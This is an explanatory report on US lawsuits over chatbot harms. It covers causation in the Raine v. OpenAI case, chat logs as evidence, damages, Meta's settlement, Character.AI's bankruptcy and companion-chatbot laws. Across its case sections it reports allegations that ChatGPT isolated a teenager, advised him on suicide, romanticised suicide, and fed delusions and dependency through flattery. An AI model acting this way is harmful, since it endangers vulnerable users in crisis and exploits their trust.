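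Researchers have had about 20 years to study social media. Economists paid people to leave Facebook for several weeks and found small improvements in well-being. They also compared US colleges as Facebook spread from one to the next and found that students' mental health got worse after it arrived. But the US National Academies of Sciences concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

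The chatbot research is much more limited. The trials described here lasted three to six weeks, nearly all the participants were adults, and the only study that lasted about a year was not an experiment. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a July 2026 review, treats dependency as a documented harm for some groups of users, but says researchers have not yet measured a causal effect across the population.

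Chatbot researchers have an advantage over social media researchers, whose experiments usually take away the whole platform. Kirk and colleagues made a chatbot warmer while leaving the rest of it much the same. Their method suits a design lawsuit, where the plaintiff has to show that a particular choice caused harm.

Kaley won while scientists were still arguing about social media's effects, so a chatbot plaintiff doesn't need to wait for a consensus. The plaintiff still needs an expert whose methods satisfy the judge. Joe Simpson, a forensic psychiatrist whom Frances interviewed, thought diagnosis would be fairly straightforward in these cases but causation would be harder to prove because there is so little robust research.

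### The dispute over Adam Raine's death

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the two sides dispute specific causation. According to Watwe, Adam's parents allege that when he told ChatGPT about his distress, it systematically isolated him from the people who loved him. They also allege that it advised him on how to end his life and offered to help him write a suicide note.

The family also blames missing safeguards. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the complaint says that ChatGPT never ended the conversation or alerted his parents. The family points out that OpenAI had programmed ChatGPT to refuse other requests automatically, including some that would infringe copyright. This helps the family argue causation because it suggests OpenAI could have stopped the conversations they blame for his death.

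In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI said that a "full reading" of Adam's chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Adam had told ChatGPT that for several years before using it, he had recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

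Adam's parents have to prove that ChatGPT contributed to his death in more than a trivial way, not that it created his suicidal thoughts. The earlier risk factors are good evidence that it didn't create them, but many people live with suicidal thoughts for years without dying by suicide. OpenAI's better argument would be that Adam was getting worse for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT and would have died anyway.

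The 100 referrals also help OpenAI less than they first appear to. They suggest that ChatGPT repeatedly detected signs of danger, which makes it harder to call the risk unforeseeable. Zuromski and colleagues describe interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported contacting a crisis line after the chatbot suggested it, and some found the suggestion distressing. The rest of each reply also matters, because Axios reported that chatbots increasingly urge users to seek support but still provide the harmful material those users asked for.

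### What chat logs can prove

Kaley's lawyers had no transcript of everything she saw on Instagram and YouTube, and the court told her jury to disregard the content. A chatbot's log can record almost everything the user and the chatbot sent each other, with the time of each message.

A plaintiff can use the chat log to show whether the user or the chatbot first raised an idea, and how soon the harm followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, for example, describes a user who turned to ChatGPT hours before she died. A defendant can use the same log to show that the user's illness began earlier, that something else had upset them, or that they ignored advice to get help.

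Both sides will quote selectively from the chat log. OpenAI's count of the times its chatbot suggested help means little without the total number of messages the user sent about suicide. A hundred suggestions would look responsible if the user sent 110 such messages, but would look like an occasional interruption if the user sent 2,000. A court may therefore need an expert to classify every message in the log.

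Even a complete log cannot show what would have happened with a safer chatbot. An expert could give Adam's messages to a newer model and compare its first reply with the one he received. But a different reply might have led him to write something else, so the comparison becomes less reliable with every message. The log also doesn't record what his family, friends or teachers said to him that day.

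### Suicide as an intervening act

YouTube's lawyer told Kaley's jury that users ultimately control how they use their devices, according to Daily Journal. The jurors still held the company liable. But courts treat suicide differently from a decision to keep watching videos.

An intervening act is something that happens between a defendant's conduct and the harm, and it can relieve the defendant of liability. Under a 1960 California appeals court decision, a defendant whose negligence leaves someone unable to resist the impulse to die can be liable for the suicide. If the person could still have resisted, the suicide counts as an independent intervening act and a negligence claim fails. When the defendant meant to cause serious mental distress, plaintiffs only have to show that the conduct was a substantial factor in the death.

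Plaintiffs in suicide cases therefore have a reason, which Kaley lacked, to allege deliberate conduct. Zane Shamblin's parents allege that OpenAI deliberately aided, advised or encouraged suicide through ChatGPT's design, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). That would be very hard to prove, because a company can design a chatbot to agree with people without wanting any of them to die. The parents may need a psychiatrist to testify about how much control their son still had if they bring an ordinary negligence claim.

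Joe Pierre, the other psychiatrist in Frances's interview, pointed to a 2017 Massachusetts case in which a court convicted a young woman of involuntary manslaughter for encouraging a friend's suicide. The case shows that a court can hold someone responsible for a death even when the person who died made the final decision. But the woman knew her friend and chose her own words, whereas a jury in a chatbot case would have to attribute the chatbot's words to a company whose staff may never have read them.

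### What could the company foresee?

Defendants are less likely to escape liability for an intervening act if they should have foreseen it. By the time Adam died in April 2025, OpenAI staff had co-written the paper on the trial that linked heavy use of ChatGPT to emotional dependence. The trial did not measure suicide, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI should have foreseen his death. ChatGPT's referrals are stronger evidence because they concern Adam himself.

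Foreseeing a death does not always create a legal duty to prevent it. In 1988 California's Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to prevent the suicide of a young man they had counselled. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT resembles those counsellors more than it resembles a hospital. The Raines can answer that ChatGPT made matters worse, as well as failing to rescue their son.

### Illness that came first

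Many chatbot plaintiffs were ill before the events they describe. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes one, a man with bipolar disorder who sued OpenAI in July, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his manic thinking. His diagnosis does not defeat the claim, because a company can generally be liable for making an existing illness worse, though not for the illness itself.

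The plaintiff has to show that the episode would have been milder, or would not have happened, without ChatGPT. Simpson compares this to the long debate over whether cannabis use is a cause or a symptom of psychosis. The chat log supports the plaintiff if it shows months of ordinary conversations, then growing flattery, and only then signs of mania, but it supports OpenAI if the plaintiff's messages were already manic on the first day.

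Mathias Habib's family may find it easier to prove causation, because their lawyers say he had no history of mental illness. But a clean medical record may only mean that nobody had noticed a problem.

### Users who broke the rules

OpenAI's answer in the Raine case also listed "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" as possible causes of the death, according to Gizmodo. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". He said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

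A user's violation of the company's terms does not usually defeat a case like this. A manufacturer in California generally has to allow for misuse it could foresee, and it is easy to foresee that teenagers will ignore a website's rules. Kaley won even though she was below Instagram's minimum age when she joined. A violation helps the company's defense more if the user worked hard to get around a safeguard, for example by repeatedly insisting that a dangerous request was for a story. California juries can also reduce an award to reflect the user's share of the fault.

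### Adults

The legal test for causation is the same for adults as for minors, but a jury may be less willing to accept that a product's design overcame an adult's judgment. Adults can also decide that they prefer a chatbot to other people. So an adult plaintiff will probably need stronger evidence of deception, illness or loss of control than a 15-year-old would.

The plaintiffs with the most sympathetic cases are children, but there is almost no direct evidence about them. Fang and colleagues' participants had an average age of about 40, Kirk and colleagues studied adults, and Zhang and colleagues' youngest participants were 18. The plaintiffs' experts will have to argue that children are at least as vulnerable as adults, which is plausible but was not tested in these studies.

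### Victims who never used the chatbot

When a user attacks someone else, the victim's family has to show that the chatbot affected the user's state of mind and that this state of mind led to the attack. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI denies that it could have foreseen the attack or had a duty to warn, according to Law360.

Even if a court finds a duty to warn, the plaintiff will have to show that a warning would have changed the outcome. A warning from OpenAI might have reached the police too late, or the police might not have acted on it. The families in the Tumbler Ridge cases have a better starting point because they allege that OpenAI's safety team had already recommended referring the shooter's account to the authorities. They would still need evidence about what the police would have done.

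Soelberg's delusions allegedly concerned his mother, Suzanne Adams, so the log may connect ChatGPT's replies to the person he killed. But her estate would still have to address the distinction Judge Seeborg drew between a known risk of suicide and a known risk of violence to others.

### Which of these harms resemble Kaley's?

Kaley's lawyers said that the platforms' features led her to use them compulsively, and that this contributed to depression and body dysmorphia over several years. Chatbot plaintiffs have more to prove if they allege that a chatbot led to a sudden death or a crime, which Kaley's lawyers did not have to explain.

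| Alleged harm | Example | What the plaintiff must connect | Help from Kaley's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsive use | A 13-year-old's alleged obsession with Gemini | Design to overuse, and overuse to illness | The most |
| Suicide after growing dependency | Zane Shamblin | Design to dependency and depression, and those to suicide | Some, up to the depression |
| Suicide after harmful replies | Adam Raine | Particular replies to the death | Little |
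| Psychosis | Mariah Hill and Garrett Works | Flattery or agreement to delusions | Little |
| Dangerous advice | The woman with epilepsy | The advice to the death | None |
| Violence against others | The Florida State University shooting | Replies to the user's crime | None |

Some cases belong in more than one row. According to McGuireWoods, Shamblin's parents say ChatGPT encouraged him to withdraw from other people, which made him dependent on it and severely depressed. A jury that accepted Kaley's account of withdrawal and depression might well accept this part of his parents' account. They also say he died after a four-hour conversation in which ChatGPT romanticised suicide. For that part, they would have to ask the jury to consider exactly what the chatbot wrote.

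## What could a successful suit win, and who would pay?

A person who proves that a chatbot harmed them can win damages, but the verdict may leave the chatbot unchanged. A state can win design changes as well as money, though the money goes to the state. Payment also depends on how much money the defendant has. Meta can afford billions of dollars, but Character.AI is bankrupt. The winning bids for its assets total about $52 million, which is not enough to pay nine awards the size of Kaley's.

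### How a $6 million award can cost billions

Meta's share of Kaley's award is $4.2 million. The company's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to Newsday, or about $4.2 million every 11 minutes. The verdict did not order Meta to remove any features.

The award matters to Meta because it raises the expected cost of the other cases. Suppose a company thinks it has a 40 percent chance of losing a $6 million case, and that a trial would cost $2 million in lawyers and experts. Going to trial then costs $4.4 million on average, so any smaller settlement saves money. With a 10 percent chance of losing, the average would be $2.6 million. A test verdict for the plaintiff raises the company's estimate of its chance of losing in every similar case.

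At $4.4 million each, the roughly 3,300 California social media cases would cost about $14.5 billion, and the 33 coordinated ChatGPT cases about $145 million. In practice, a company would pay less for the weaker cases. Large settlements often scale payments by factors such as the plaintiff's age, diagnosis and length of use.

The time trials take adds to the pressure to settle. If one judge tried the cases one after another at six weeks each, the ChatGPT cases would take just under four years and the social media cases about 380 years. OpenAI could realistically fight every case it faces in San Francisco, but Meta has to settle most of its cases or get a higher court to end them.

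School districts are also seeking money from social media companies. Breathitt County, a small district in Kentucky, sought more than $60 million for a 15-year programme to address the effects of social media on its pupils. Its suit was a test case for about 1,200 others, Fortune (2026) reported. Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube all settled with the district in May for undisclosed sums, but those settlements don't cover the other districts. If each of the others sought as much, their claims would total about $72 billion. Chatbot makers do not yet face a comparable group of plaintiffs.

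Even a small number of cases can be enough to bring a settlement. Character.AI and Google settled with five families before there was any verdict, perhaps because a trial over a child's death would have been damaging whatever the jury awarded. Many of the ChatGPT cases also involve deaths, for which a jury might award far more than Kaley received. No jury has yet set damages in such a case, but if the award were $50 million each, 33 cases would cost $1.65 billion.

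### What New Mexico won

A state can win far more than an individual plaintiff, as New Mexico's case against Meta shows. In March, a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and ordered it to pay $375 million, or $5,000 per violation. In August, a judge added $567 million after ruling that Meta had created a public nuisance, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*. The total is about 157 times Kaley's award.

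New Mexico also obtained a ban on romantic and sexualised conversations between Meta's chatbots and minors, according to the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez. This is the closest the social media cases have come to restricting simulated attachment, and it did not result from Kaley's verdict. In August, Torrez was drafting a state law on chatbots and children, which suggests he did not think an order against one company was enough.

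In April, Meta threatened to withdraw its apps from New Mexico rather than comply with the court. A company can make that threat more easily to a state of about two million people than to most of the country.

### The national settlement with Meta

On 26 August, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories for up to $17.1 billion. Texas made a separate deal worth more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). New Mexico already had a judgment against Meta. Florida was the only state left with neither a settlement nor a judgment. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the payouts "peanuts" and promised to see Meta at trial, Orlando Weekly reported.

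Meta may not have to pay the full amount. New Jersey's attorney general put the minimum at $12.1 billion, according to PPC Land. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, explains that Meta can withhold about $5.3 billion until YouTube and TikTok, which did not sign the settlement, adopt some of the same changes and each pay a similar sum. These two figures do not quite add up to the announced total.

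The payments for the two settlements are also spread over about a decade. At $1.8 billion a year, they would equal a little under 1 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue. Newsday reported that Meta's shares rose about 1 percent on the day. Investors may have expected worse, or been relieved that the trial was over.

None of this money compensates individual users. Colorado's share, for example, is close to $615 million over nine years, and the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026) says the state will spend it on the mental health and safety of its children. PPC Land points out that the settlement leaves personal injury and school district cases open, so the other plaintiffs in Kaley's proceeding can continue.

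The design changes are more relevant to chatbots than the dollar amounts. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes. The right-hand column of the table below shows what a similar order might require of a chatbot maker.

| What Meta must do for minors | Possible equivalent for a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Limit Instagram and Facebook to two hours a day combined | A daily limit on conversation |
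| Impose pauses after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use | Breaks in long conversations |
| Block feeds and notifications from midnight to 6 a.m. | No companion conversations at night |
| Stop push notifications during school hours | No messages from characters asking the user to come back |
| Hide like counts and turn off filters that mimic cosmetic surgery | Nothing close, though limits on flattery would have a similar aim |
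| Check ages more effectively | The same |

The time limits last five years. If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept comparable terms, the limit becomes one hour on each platform for ten years. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance.

Much of what Kaley complained about is on this list, including notifications, likes and beauty filters. Meta may keep infinite scroll, but the pauses will interrupt it. The states therefore got changes that Kaley's damages award could not give her, although the deal was still subject to court approval when the attorneys general announced it.

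Most of these terms would work for a chatbot without anyone having to judge what it says. But they would miss much of what chatbot plaintiffs object to. A companion could spend two hours a day telling a 14-year-old that it loved her and stay within the time limit. A block at midnight could also cut off someone in distress, so a chatbot maker would need a way to connect that person with human help.

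The published summaries list no rule on Meta's own chatbots. Torrez told Fortune that he had hoped the national deal would include New Mexico's ban on romantic conversations with minors. The states kept the right to pursue certain other investigations into Meta, identified in a letter dated 25 August. PPC Land notes that the letter was not attached to the judgment, so it is unclear whether any of those investigations involve chatbots.

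### What the states could win from OpenAI

The states suing OpenAI are making legal claims much like those that succeeded against Meta. Florida is suing for public nuisance, and the other nine are relying mainly on consumer protection law, which generally lets a court impose a penalty for each violation and order a company to stop the conduct.

How a judge counts violations can matter more than the penalty for each. At New Mexico's rate of $5,000 per violation, OpenAI would owe $500 million if a state proved 100,000 violations, but only $5,000 if the judge treated one misleading age rating as a single violation.

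The states may also win something narrower than a redesign. When a company has misled people, the natural remedy is to make it tell the truth. OpenAI might satisfy a court by changing ChatGPT's age ratings and warning parents about dependency, without making the chatbot less warm. A judge can order more after a nuisance ruling, because the purpose is to end the interference with public health or safety. The order could include age checks, time limits or money for treatment.

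A settlement could go further than any of these rulings, since OpenAI can agree to terms that a court might not be able to impose. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said the Meta deal went "well beyond what any court has ordered or is likely to order". A promise to stop a chatbot from professing love to minors, for example, would be easier to get by agreement, because the company would be giving up its free speech defence voluntarily.

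Age checks also burden adults. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that the Meta settlement will subject everyone to "invasive age assurance". Adults may mind this more with a companion chatbot than with Instagram, because an identity document could link their names to very private conversations.

### When the defendant is bankrupt

The tobacco comparison depends on a defendant that can keep paying. The cigarette companies in the 1998 settlement went on selling cigarettes, and Meta can pay the states out of future advertising revenue. But Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale.

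Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and says Character.AI blamed high development costs. In the blog post that Dupré quotes, the company also cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The lawsuits therefore seem to have contributed to the bankruptcy, but there is no good evidence that they were the main cause.

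Character.AI held its auction on 1 December. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named two winners:

- Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid more than $32 million in cash and other consideration for the app, the brand and the AI models.
- Disney bid $20 million for a permanent but non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property, and for some of its legal claims against others.

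The first bid includes $24.7 million in cash, and the purchase covers 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The court still has to approve both deals. It has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sales around the end of the month.

Character.AI wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to the court's sale notice, which the company reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge agrees, a family whose child was harmed in 2025 generally could not sue the new owner and would have to claim a share of the sale money instead. The new owner would still be responsible for harm its own conduct causes after the sale.

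In a bankruptcy, lenders with collateral and the lawyers and bankers handling the case usually get paid first. People with injury claims normally rank with other unsecured creditors, such as unpaid suppliers. Suppose $30 million is left for unsecured creditors who are owed $50 million. Each would get 60 cents on the dollar. If ten families then proved claims of $6 million each, everyone's share would fall to about 27 cents, and each family would receive about $1.6 million. Insurance could add to that, but a larger verdict would mostly move money from one creditor to another.

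Bankruptcy also halts most private suits against the company, at least for a time. States can generally continue cases that protect the public, such as Kentucky's, but they cannot simply collect a penalty ahead of other creditors. Families who settled in January are safest if they have already received their money. The settlement terms are secret, so it is unclear whether Character.AI still owed any of them money when it filed.

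### The states' conditions for the sale

Two days after the bankruptcy began, 40 attorneys general filed a notice warning that a buyer could undo Character.AI's safety measures. They asked for any sale to include protections for children and consumers. They also raised concerns about the sensitive information people had given the chatbot characters, some of which posed as psychologists or doctors (Minnesota Attorney General, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026).

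The states set nine conditions, but the company's 48-page draft sale contract contained none of them, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. The judge could write conditions into the order approving the sale, and The News International reports that state regulators were still objecting before the December hearing.

Character.AI has since addressed some of the states' concerns. It says it won't transfer accounts or data from users under 18 to Smirks and Pangs, and that the buyer will keep running the app and is committed to its safety standards. But the company can only hold back accounts it knows belong to minors. If Kentucky is right that children got in with false birth dates, the buyer will receive some of their conversations, treated as adults' conversations. The commitment to safety standards would also be much easier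 to enforce if it were in the court's order rather than in a press release.

### Could families collect from Google?

Google can pay, and Character.AI's bankruptcy would not normally protect Google as a co-defendant. Besides Google's wealth, its ties to Character.AI give families a reason to sue it. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Character.AI's founders and dozens of their colleagues, Dupré reports. That is more than 50 times what Character.AI's assets sold for at auction.

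But to make Google pay, a family has to show that Google itself did something wrong, as Megan Garcia alleged. It isn't enough that Character.AI can't pay. The settlements ended the cases before a jury could decide whether Google had done anything wrong.

Even a win against Google might not cover the whole loss. In a California negligence case, each defendant can be liable for all of the plaintiff's economic losses, such as medical bills, but only for its own share of losses like grief and pain. Suppose a jury awarded $1 million for economic losses and $5 million for the rest, and assigned Google 20 percent of the fault. Google would owe up to $2 million. The family would have to seek the other $4 million from the bankrupt company. The rules differ in other states.

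A problem for Futrelle's argument is that damages may be a weaker restraint on the companies that depend most on users' attachment. Many makers of dedicated companion apps are small and may have little money to pay damages, whereas OpenAI, Google and Meta can pay but have other sources of income.

### State laws on companion chatbots

A statute can impose duties on companies of any size before anyone gets hurt. It also means plaintiffs don't have to argue about whether a chatbot is like Instagram.

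California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over a continuing relationship. It exempts chatbots that a business uses only for purposes such as customer service. The definition depends on what the chatbot can do, not how the company advertises it, so a general assistant may qualify.

The operator must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled. It must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. For users it knows to be minors, it must also:

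- disclose that they are talking to AI
- remind them at least every three hours, during continuing conversations, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct

A person injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Suppose a 14-year-old talked to a companion for four hours without a break on each of 100 days and never received a reminder. If a court counted each missing reminder as a violation, the minimum award would be $100,000. The law reduces the problem of causation, but the plaintiff still has to show an injury that resulted from the violation.

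The larger benefit may be in ordinary negligence cases. California courts can presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a safety law and caused the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. A family whose child died after a chatbot ignored the required suicide protocol could use that presumption instead of asking jurors to decide what a careful company would have done. Another California law, Assembly Bill 316, stops companies from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

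Senate Bill 243 does not prohibit affection, flattery or replies that discourage users from leaving, and its rules for minors apply only when the operator knows the user's age. It also came too late for the families of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine to rely on it. The family of the 13-year-old who used Gemini on a school laptop has a better chance of doing so, at least for conversations in 2026.

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Operators must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also tell users of any age that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, so a bereaved family cannot sue under it.

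Washington and Oregon passed companion chatbot laws in 2026 that take effect on 1 January 2027. Both allow private suits and restrict manipulative ways of keeping minors engaged. They are much closer to the subject of Kaley's case than California's law is. A reply that makes a child feel guilty for saying goodbye could break the law even if the child never became ill, although a private plaintiff would still need to show some injury.

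### Bills in Congress

Two Senate bills would do more for chatbot plaintiffs than Kaley's verdict can, if Congress passed them.

| Bill | Main provisions as introduced | Who could sue | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Treats AI systems as products; makes developers liable for defective design and failure to warn | Individuals, states and the US attorney general | Introduced September 2025 |
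| GUARD Act | Requires age checks for chatbots; bans AI companions for minors; requires reminders every 30 minutes that the chatbot is not human | States and the US attorney general | Introduced October 2025 |

The AI LEAD Act would also limit companies' ability to escape liability through their terms of use. Plaintiffs would still have to identify a defect and prove that it caused their injury, and companies could still raise a First Amendment defense.

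The GUARD Act deals with access rather than compensation. It would have kept Sewell off Character.AI if the age checks had worked, but for an adult like Jonathan Gavalas, it would only have required Gemini to remind him that it was not a person. It would also impose criminal fines of up to $100,000 on companies that knowingly or recklessly offer chatbots that encourage suicide or encourage minors to engage in sexual conduct.

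Congress has been slow to act even on social media, where the evidence and public pressure are older. Gioino reported in August that the Kids Online Safety Act got through a committee in March 2026 and then stalled again.

Congress could also hurt plaintiffs by overriding state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump returned to the idea that December. In an executive order, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a proposal for a federal law that would replace them but should leave state child safety laws alone. Congress could override California's statute with such a law, but an executive order cannot do so by itself.

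The effect of any such law would depend on its wording. If it overrode only state laws written specifically for AI, plaintiffs could lose their claims under Senate Bill 243 but keep their negligence claims, which rest on general law. If it also barred negligence claims over AI systems, the families in San Francisco could lose their cases even if those cases closely resembled Kaley's. An exception for child safety might save the claims of minors but not those of adults.
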